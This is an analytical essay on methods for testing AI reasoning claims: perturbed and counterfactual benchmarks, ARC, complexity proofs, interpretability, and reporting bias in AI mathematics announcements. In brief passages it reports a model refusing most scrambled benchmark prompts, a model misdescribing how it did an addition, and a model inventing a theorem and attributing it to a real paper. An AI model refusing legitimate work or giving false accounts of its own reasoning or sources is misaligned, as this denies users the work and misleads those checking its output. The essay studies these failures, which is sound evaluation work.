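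The GPT-4o in this rerun was the August 2024 version, so later progress cannot explain why its drop disappeared. But removing ambiguous clauses probably also removed the most tempting ones, since a clause misleads by seeming relevant. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every published failure. In one problem, prices were 10% lower last year and the question was what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview applied the 10% reduction anyway. Giving the problems to people would separate ambiguous clauses from merely tempting ones. If careful adults also subtract the small kiwis, the problem is flawed.

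#### Changing the method, the text or the answer

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method the same, so a model could pass by applying a memorised method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, therefore made two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The original method still worked on the simple version, while the hard version looked almost the same but needed a different method. The model o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67%, 62% and 39%, respectively.

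The comparison with the simple versions rules out memorised answers as the main source of o1-mini's high score. But the hard versions are also harder mathematics, so difficulty explains part of the last drop, and we can't tell how much without scores from people or from equally hard new problems. The wrong answers are more informative. One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting next to one another. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and each must sit next to the previous speaker, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those failures it reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. From a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that 40% of o1-mini's failures came from this kind of memorisation.

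Other testers keep the mathematics the same but disguise the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) transformed problems from a difficult American school competition in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word or writing the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo nearly all of these changes. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some smaller open models lost about half.

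Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52%, but because it refused to answer most of the scrambled prompts. Its safety filters may have misclassified them as attacks. A critic who looked only at the average would have counted this loss as a reasoning gap. The open models' losses need a similar check, since Golikov and colleagues marked answers that reached a 32,000-token limit as wrong, and decoding a scrambled problem uses some of those tokens.

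A third option is to make a small change that reverses the correct answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic problems by swapping words such as "or" and "and", and used a theorem prover to work out the new answer. As a control, they made similar edits that left the answer unchanged. On the FOLIO problem set, the control edits changed the accuracy of seven small open models by no more than 6 points in either direction, while edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy by 5 to 29 points. The comparison is well controlled because both kinds of edit disturb the wording to a similar degree.

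It is less clear that the models were recalling old answers. After an edit changed the correct answer, models gave the old one 16% to 42% of the time. But FOLIO has three possible answers, so a model that picks a wrong answer at random will pick the old one half the time. The gap was also much smaller on a second set of problems, about putting objects in order, where Qwen3-4B lost only 0.3 points.

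Thatikonda and colleagues also found that average accuracy can stay steady while many individual results change. Gemma3-27B solved 81% of the FOLIO problems before any edits and 82% after one control edit, but 16% of its results on the edited problems had switched between right and wrong. To interpret such a figure, a tester should also ask each unedited question twice, because many models give varying answers even when the question is unchanged.

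### Counterfactual tasks

A counterfactual task changes a rule instead of the details of a problem, as the letter-string puzzles with shuffled alphabets did. *Reasoning or Reciting* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, applied the idea to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, drawing and chess.

Addition is a simple example of the method. The tester first asks for 27 + 62 in ordinary numbers, which is 89. The tester then asks for the same sum in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The answer is now 100, though the procedure of adding each column and carrying is the same. As with the shuffled alphabets, the tester separately checks whether the model has understood the new rule, for instance by asking for the number after 48 in base nine, which is 50.

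Models did substantially worse on the changed versions, with or without a chain of thought, though usually still better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) interpreted the findings as showing that the models have some abstract problem-solving ability but often rely on narrow procedures that transfer poorly. That seems right for those models, because they did better on the changed versions than recitation alone would allow but worse than a fully general method would.

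Later, smaller models can show drops just as large. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models on problems whose stated rules contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The models' written reasoning indicated that they had relied on the familiar facts instead of the stated rules.

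One objection is that people would also be worse at adding in base nine. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues accepted that this may be true under time pressure, but thought people would do well with enough time to work and correct themselves. This is Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance again, and it suggests a better test. If a drop comes from lack of practice, more time should shrink it, and the errors should be slips such as a forgotten carry. If the model is reciting, it should keep answering 89 no matter how long it works.

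### New and hidden problems

Altered problems still resemble their originals. A stricter approach is to write problems of a new kind and keep them secret. François Chollet gave the theoretical case for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough hand-written knowledge. Instead, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in his formula, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is roughly

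$$I\propto\text{average over tasks of }\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has already met, priors are its built-in knowledge, and experience is the practice it has had. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of games scores lower than a child who plays as well after a hundred games.

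Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language model, so Chollet built a test that tries to hold them fixed. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules use only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organisers keep some puzzles private so that developers cannot train on them.

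The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses rules that interact or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the controls.

| Version | People | Early AI results | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 64% on average on a public set | About 20% for the winner of the 2020 competition | 75.7% for a version of o3 in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation; over 90% for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later |
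| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | Low single digits | 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can complete every game | Under 1% for leading models | |

The early failures on ARC-AGI-1 were good negative evidence. Ordinary people could solve the puzzles, recall could not help much, and language models kept failing for years while their scores on other tests rose. Those systems were probably poor at inferring new rules from a few examples. But the stronger conclusion, that language models could never do it, proved wrong once developers trained models to reason at length. On ARC-AGI-2, the same shift from failure to success took less than a year. The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 are for models from March 2026, and developers have released several generations since.

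A human average and a human panel are different standards. If at least two people solved each puzzle, the puzzles are solvable, but a typical person may not solve them all. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that finishes a level but takes many more actions than people gets only a small part of the credit, so a system that scores under 1% may have finished more than 1% of the levels. People also see the grids as pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of digits, which may be an auxiliary factor. A tester could check this by giving some people the digits instead.

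A high score is also limited evidence of general reasoning. Keeping the test puzzles secret rules out memorised answers, but developers can still generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which by Chollet's definition adds experience without adding intelligence. The version of o3 that scored 75.7% had trained on public ARC puzzles. Its result is still some evidence of generality because each private puzzle had a new rule, but success on a new format soon after its release would be better evidence.

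### Ability profiles

The methods described so far all compare two sets of problems. A profile of a model's results across several areas lets a tester check whether the model does worse in one area than its other results predict. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called ADeLe.

Researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of particular fields. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and rises to 5 or more. A language model used the scales to rate over 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions and plotted, for each scale, how a model's success falls as the demand rises. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its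 18 ability levels form its profile. The researchers also trained a program to predict from the demands of a new question whether a given model would answer it correctly. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o.

That figure needs a baseline for comparison. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, someone who always predicts success would be right 80% of the time.

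To find a systematic gap, a tester can look for a kind of question on which a model does much worse than predicted. Suppose the model's profile predicts a score of 80% on 200 new puzzles about legal rules with exceptions, and it scores 50%. The standard error is under 3 points, so the shortfall is not due to chance. The model may have trouble with exceptions, or the scales may leave out another demand of these puzzles, such as keeping track of long definitions. To find out, the tester can write new puzzles with exceptions but short definitions, and others about exceptions in sport or cookery. If the shortfall appears in all of them, trouble with exceptions is a good candidate for a real gap.

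Rating the demands of a test can also expose its faults. ADeLe showed that a logical reasoning benchmark taken from civil service examinations also required specialist knowledge, so a system that failed it might have lacked that knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

#### What a common factor shows

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. David Ilić reported in 2023 that a single statistical factor accounted for 85% of the variation between models on a set of benchmarks. He compared it with *g*, the factor that psychologists find in human test scores. This may seem to show that models have one general ability.

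A common factor describes differences between models, however, not what any of them can do. Consider three models:

| | Arithmetic | Law | Reading maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 2% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 4% |
| Model C | 60% | 80% | 6% |

The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for all the variation. Yet even the best model fails almost every question about maps. A factor like this could arise because larger models with more training data do better at everything, whether or not they use the same method for every task. It also covers only the abilities that the benchmarks test.

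The common factor is still useful to someone looking for gaps. If model D scored 60% on arithmetic and 80% on law, but its maps score was far from the 6% or so that the pattern predicts, the difference would be worth investigating. A strong common factor is also some evidence against the view that models learn separate tricks for each benchmark, since that would give more uneven results.

### One striking failure against many successes

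Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The dispute over it is about how much a few failures on altered problems should count. In a typical test, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam reads the label but has never looked inside. A child who understands false beliefs will answer that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate.

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved most stories like this. Tomer Ullman answered a few weeks later in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made the bag transparent, or said that Sam could not read, or had Sam fill the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe the label. Ullman argued that we should start out sceptical of such abilities in machines and give outlying failures more weight than average success.

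A single failure can outweigh many successes if it comes from a version of the test that models with and without the ability pass at different rates. Suppose one kind of model tracks beliefs and another only recognises the familiar story, and both pass the standard version 95% of the time. Passes on that version, however many, give no evidence about which kind of model is being tested. But if the belief tracker fails the transparent-bag version 5% of the time and the story recogniser fails it 90% of the time, a single failure there is 18 times as likely to come from a story recogniser as from a belief tracker, a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05.

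The usual reply is that people also fail altered items. They skim, miss a word like "transparent", or assume a puzzle is the one they already know. If genuine belief trackers pass the altered version only 60% of the time, the same failure favours the story recogniser by only 0.90/0.40, or about 2 to 1. One failure is then weak evidence, so the tester needs many altered stories and a comparison group of people who have read them under the same conditions.

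The alteration may also require something besides theory of mind. Pi and colleagues examined the transparent-bag failures in 2024 and found that models often missed a common-sense step, that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Whether this excuses the models is debatable, because the step combines a fact about materials with the understanding that people come to know things by looking, which is close to the core of theory of mind.

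Kosinski's 2024 version of the test addressed part of Ullman's objection. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to earn credit, so one that always answered according to the label would have solved none of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard theory-of-mind tests but remain brittle when testers make simple changes. The survey selects cases because they are failures, so it does not show how common this brittleness is, and the models it discusses on this point are far behind the best models of late 2026.

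Ullman's rule is right for claims that a model has a general method, if the alteration leaves the required reasoning unchanged, people almost always pass, and the failure recurs in new stories with the same change. The transparent-bag test probably met these conditions for GPT-3.5. The reply about human error is right when the alteration lowers people's accuracy about as much as the model's, or when the failures do not recur predictably. Average success is also the better guide to how often a model will be right on ordinary cases, if those cases resemble the ones in the test.

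## Arguing from architecture and from what happens inside the model

Failed tests cover only the configurations that somebody tried. Two other kinds of argument might avoid this problem. A mathematical proof about a type of network could cover every possible prompt and course of training, and inspecting a network's internal workings could reveal which methods it uses.

### What a perceptron cannot compute

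The best-known proof of this kind is in *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Suppose the two inputs record whether each of two guests has arrived, with 1 for yes, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is there. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions, for no guests, each guest alone, and both:

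$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1+w_2>\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find a solution.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that apply small detectors to parts of an image and then weigh the detectors' outputs. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one of its detectors covers the whole image.

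An extra layer solves the problem of the two guests. One unit detects that at least one guest has arrived, another detects that both have, and the output is 1 when only the first unit is active. The book therefore doesn't show the limits of neural networks in general, though many people read it that way. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could compute more. They guessed that extending the approach to several layers would be sterile, but they had not proved this. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised a practical way to train multilayer networks.

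### What a transformer can compute before it writes anything

Transformers have a similar limit. Suppose five people sit in a row, and each instruction in a list tells two of them to swap places. The task is to work out who ends up where. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve problems like this for lists of every length. Such a transformer has a fixed number of layers, while the number of steps that must be done in order grows with the list.

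The limit holds for any weights, but it assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proof also relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that circuits of fixed depth (the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$) are weaker than circuits whose depth can grow slowly with the input (the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$). The limit rules out only perfect accuracy at every length. A large enough transformer could always be right on lists of up to 100 swaps, or any other fixed maximum.

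A chain of thought lifts the limit, because the model can write down the new seating order after each swap and read it back. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing more steps before it answers:

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, but still not whether one-way streets connect two places |
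| About $n$ | Any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the swaps |
| Any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gains in the last two rows require a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The steps can also require a lot of computation, since $n^2$ steps for an input of 10,000 tokens is 100 million.

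Both limits rule out success for every choice of weights, which no set of failed tests can do. But each applies to only one configuration, a perceptron with one layer or a transformer that answers in one pass, so a critic can't use the one-pass limit against a model that reasons at length. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can't solve problems outside polynomial time, but neither can an ordinary computer running in polynomial time. The one-pass limit still helps testers, because it predicts that a model forced to answer at once will eventually fail as the list of swaps gets longer.

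### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument about training itself. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by learning from data. They apply the result to whole minds and to substantial parts of cognition, such as reasoning and language, and conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

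They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and human behaviour. She may use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program $A$, below some maximum size, that does slightly better than chance:

$$P(A\text{ does something a person might do})\ \ge\ \text{chance}+\epsilon(n)$$

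Chance is the fraction of all possible behaviours that a person might plausibly show in the situation, and $n$ is the length of the situation's description. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only some of the time, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives example questions with their yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some small, fast program always gives the right answer or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow out of reach as the problem gets larger.

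Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

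### Which premise carries the weight

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning during the argument. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, the learning method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, so $\mathcal{D}$ becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those other examples, and then the contradiction would disappear. In symbols, with $M$ standing for any fast learning method, the proof establishes the statement on the left, but the conclusion needs the one on the right:

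$$\forall M\;\exists\mathcal{D}:\ M\text{ fails on }\mathcal{D}\qquad\qquad\forall M:\ M\text{ fails on }\mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}$$

To show that the gap matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

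The generous conditions given to Dr. Ingenia don't fix the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues say these conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data does make her task easier than the real one, but having to cope with every possible distribution may make it much harder. Similarly, logic puzzles are intractable in general but easy when every clue links only two statements, however many clues there are.

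The distribution of human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, can exploit such structure. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no feasible method can exploit its structure.

One might try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results are very hard to predict. If the data includes such behaviour, part of it may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that including the intermediate steps in the data may make the behaviour learnable. Without them, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that doesn't show that people can't reason.

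So the argument depends on human behaviour being as hard to learn as the worst case, which van Rooij and colleagues do not prove. Guerzhoy doesn't prove the opposite, and agrees that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, and a system could reason well without behaving much like a person.

Van Rooij and colleagues also expect rigorous tests to expose large differences between AI systems and people. If a system seems very human-like, they write, "then you are not testing it critically enough". This is reasonable advice to a tester, but a critic who treats every success as a sign of weak testing makes the claim that these differences exist impossible to refute.

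### Tracing a two-step inference and a sum

Researchers can also look for reasoning inside a trained model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, does this with the company's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, made the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They could then see which words' patterns were active while the model worked, and replace one with another.

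One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

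The pattern for "spider" might have contained some of the pattern for "8", so the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. For the calculation $(4+17)\times2+7$, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 became prominent in that order.

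The model could also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. In a larger set of swaps, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Separate memorised answers to each question would not explain these successes. Country swaps worked best, while those of number words worked poorly.

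When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Suppression hurt its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps. This fits the theory of chain of thought, since a model that writes down an intermediate result relies less on holding it internally.

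These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that the models do no reasoning at all, because changing an unstated intermediate conclusion changed the answer as it would if the models were reasoning from that conclusion. In a commentary on the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. The experiments are weaker evidence about general reasoning, because they relied on facts about spiders and France that any language model would have learned.

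The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer, while another found its last digit, 5, using memorised sums of single digits. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

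This method combines a rough estimate with memorised facts. A method can use memorised facts and still be general. People also know 6 + 9 by heart, and 100 such sums are enough for adding numbers of any length if the rule for combining them is general. The weak point is the estimate, which for two ten-digit numbers would have to be accurate to within about ten in a total of up to 20 billion. A model that had only this method should therefore do much worse on sums of long numbers, which a tester can check.

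### When an unusual method is a poor one

Millière and Rathkopf argue that this odd way of adding doesn't show that the model can't add. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that if a model matches people by a substantially different method, its method must lack generality. They judge a method by whether it works on new cases. A huge table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition, but a general algorithm would, however strange it looked. In their view, human abilities are a good starting point for finding out what a model can do, but a model doesn't have to work as people do to have an ability.

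The critic can fairly reply that some of these methods do fail to generalise. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers trained transformers to add or multiply numbers with many digits. Despite major advances and task-specific adjustments, the networks never became perfectly accurate on numbers longer than those in their training. Perfection is a high standard, since people also make mistakes in long multiplication, but if the errors begin where the training lengths end, they are systematic.

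The game of Nim gives a clearer case. Players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The rule for perfect play is simple. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sizes are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 makes every column even and wins against any defence.

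Søren Riis, quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, reports that programs trained through self-play, in the style of the chess and Go program AlphaZero, can become competitive at Nim but still miss the best move in many positions. The rule for finding that move depends on whether a count is odd or even, which was also difficult for the perceptrons Minsky and Papert studied. These programs are evidence that a system can play well without having learned the underlying principle, but this evidence doesn't extend to language models, whose training data may include the rule.

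Neither side needs to treat human methods as the standard. The critic has to identify the model's method, work out where it should break down, and test the model there. If the model fails as predicted, the critic can object that its method doesn't generalise, whether or not a person would have used it.

### What inspection can certify as absent

Researchers can show that a model has some method for a task by finding one mechanism, but to show that it has no general method, they must account for everything in the model that might contain one. Finding a crude shortcut doesn't rule out a general method, because a network can hold both a general circuit and a more limited one for the same task.

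Nobody has a complete account of a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that producing one has proven difficult.

Current methods also miss much of what happens inside a model. The search for "spider" can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it finds make up at most 10% of the variation in a model's internal activity at any layer. When swapping number words failed to change an answer, the researchers could not tell whether the model handled numbers some other way or their method had missed the relevant pattern. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that follows the computation through a "replacement model", in which easier-to-read components approximate parts of the original. The trace could miss a mechanism in the original that the replacement fails to reproduce. According to Astral Codex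 Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the concepts in the same model got different results.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that roughly 90% of the units he examined in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, have one main function. Mowshowitz considers this an important finding but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even if the estimate is right, researchers could know what each unit responds to without knowing what thousands of them compute together, and a general method for solving unfamiliar problems would probably involve many units.

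## Judging announced successes when failures go unreported

Much of the evidence about what AI systems can do comes from announced successes, which can mislead as a collection even when each one is genuine. The psychologist Edward Thorndike made this complaint about animal research in *Animal Intelligence* (1898). Dogs often get lost, and nobody reports it to a scientific magazine. But when one dog finds its way home across New York, people repeat the story until it seems typical of dogs. This distortion, now called reporting bias, arises because people choose to report what they think is worth telling. To avoid it, Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open with a loop or a lever, and timed every trial. The times fell gradually, which suggested that the cats were learning by trial and error rather than by sudden insight into how the latch worked.

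In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field was "starving for a few carefully documented failures". He complained that researchers tended to describe half-built programs as if they worked, so the next student could not find out which methods had already failed.

Thorndike's readers did not know how many dogs had got lost, and nobody can calculate a success rate from reported successes without knowing the total number of attempts.

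### What the announcements leave out

AI mathematics in 2026 is a good case to study because experts or computers can check a proof, and because several groups have counted failures as well as successes. Tao thinks reporting bias in the public evidence is severe. He says people who announce results often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much human help the system had, how much computation it used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. His template for capability claims has blanks for cost, supervision and success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that different models are also not systematically tested on the same problems, so it is hard to tell which models could have produced a given result.

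In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not mentioned how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. Even the cost of the successes is unclear. Willison understood it to be under $2,000 for each problem, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as putting the cost of the tokens needed for "these problems" at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each.

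We can't infer much about the success rate from either figure. If the model solved only 1% of such problems, OpenAI would have had to try about 1,000 to get ten solutions. That would have cost $200,000 at $200 a problem, or $2 million at $2,000, and a large AI company could afford either. Failures may also cost more than successes, because a failed attempt often continues until it reaches its spending limit.

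In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* stated that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not name the problems at the time, and some mathematicians criticised the lack of detail. They did not know how many problems the model had attempted and could not check the successes it was credited with.

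An announced solution may also turn out to be an old one. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions in the literature. Finding forgotten proofs is useful, but it takes a different ability from producing new ones. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since that October, mostly through literature search.

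### Records that include the failures

Some groups have published both the number of attempts and the number of successes. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* put the success rate at 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. The same article reported a solution to problem 281 that Tao called perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI system solving an open problem. A reader who saw only the news of that solution would not have known how rarely such attempts succeed.

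The numerator also depends on what counts as a solution. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, the database's website, has separate labels for answers that reviewers accept, answers that reproduce a known result, and answers that fit the wording of a problem but miss its point.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors to an open library had written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agent resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine came from seven problems, since some statements were parts or variants of the same problem, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

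The two then built their own test, also called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most difficult and interesting still open. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

First Proof, the project that Tao singled out as an exception, also counts failures. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports them in as much detail as the successes. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, for instance, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the answer from it. McDermott wanted this sort of documented failure, from which the next user can learn what to check.

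To avoid choosing problems by hand, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 of the papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of the conjectures. Another instance of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, but no expert checked them.

The largest record came from OpenAI, which released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model.

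| Record | Successes | How the problems were chosen | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős attempt database, January 2026 | 1% to 2% | Problems from Bloom's website | Varied |
| Erdős statements in Lean | 9 of 353 (2.5%) | Every statement in the library at the time | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| First Proof, second batch, June 2026 | 7 of 10 for at least one of four systems | Unpublished, with known proofs of at most 8 pages | $117 to $4,799 per system |
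| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 2 of 68 (3%) for the best of five models | Bloom's choice of difficult and interesting problems | $300 per problem |
| Random recent conjectures, October 2026 | Candidate answers to 125 of 200 (63%) | Random draw from new preprints | About $3 for all three passes |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | OpenAI's choice | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result |
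| First Proof, third batch, October 2026 | 9 of 10 for the best system | Unpublished, with known proofs of at most 12 pages | $1,888 for the best system |

### Why nobody can rank these rates

The two tests in the table used very different problems, so their results don't rank AI systems or show that they improved from 3% in September to 90% in October. GPT-6 Astra took part in both tests. It resolved 3% of Bloom's conjectures and, according to First Proof (2026), 7 of the 10 problems in the third batch, at a total cost of $36. The pre-release and released versions may differ, but much less than the problems do. Bloom chose conjectures that had mostly resisted mathematicians for decades, while every First Proof problem had a known proof of moderate length.

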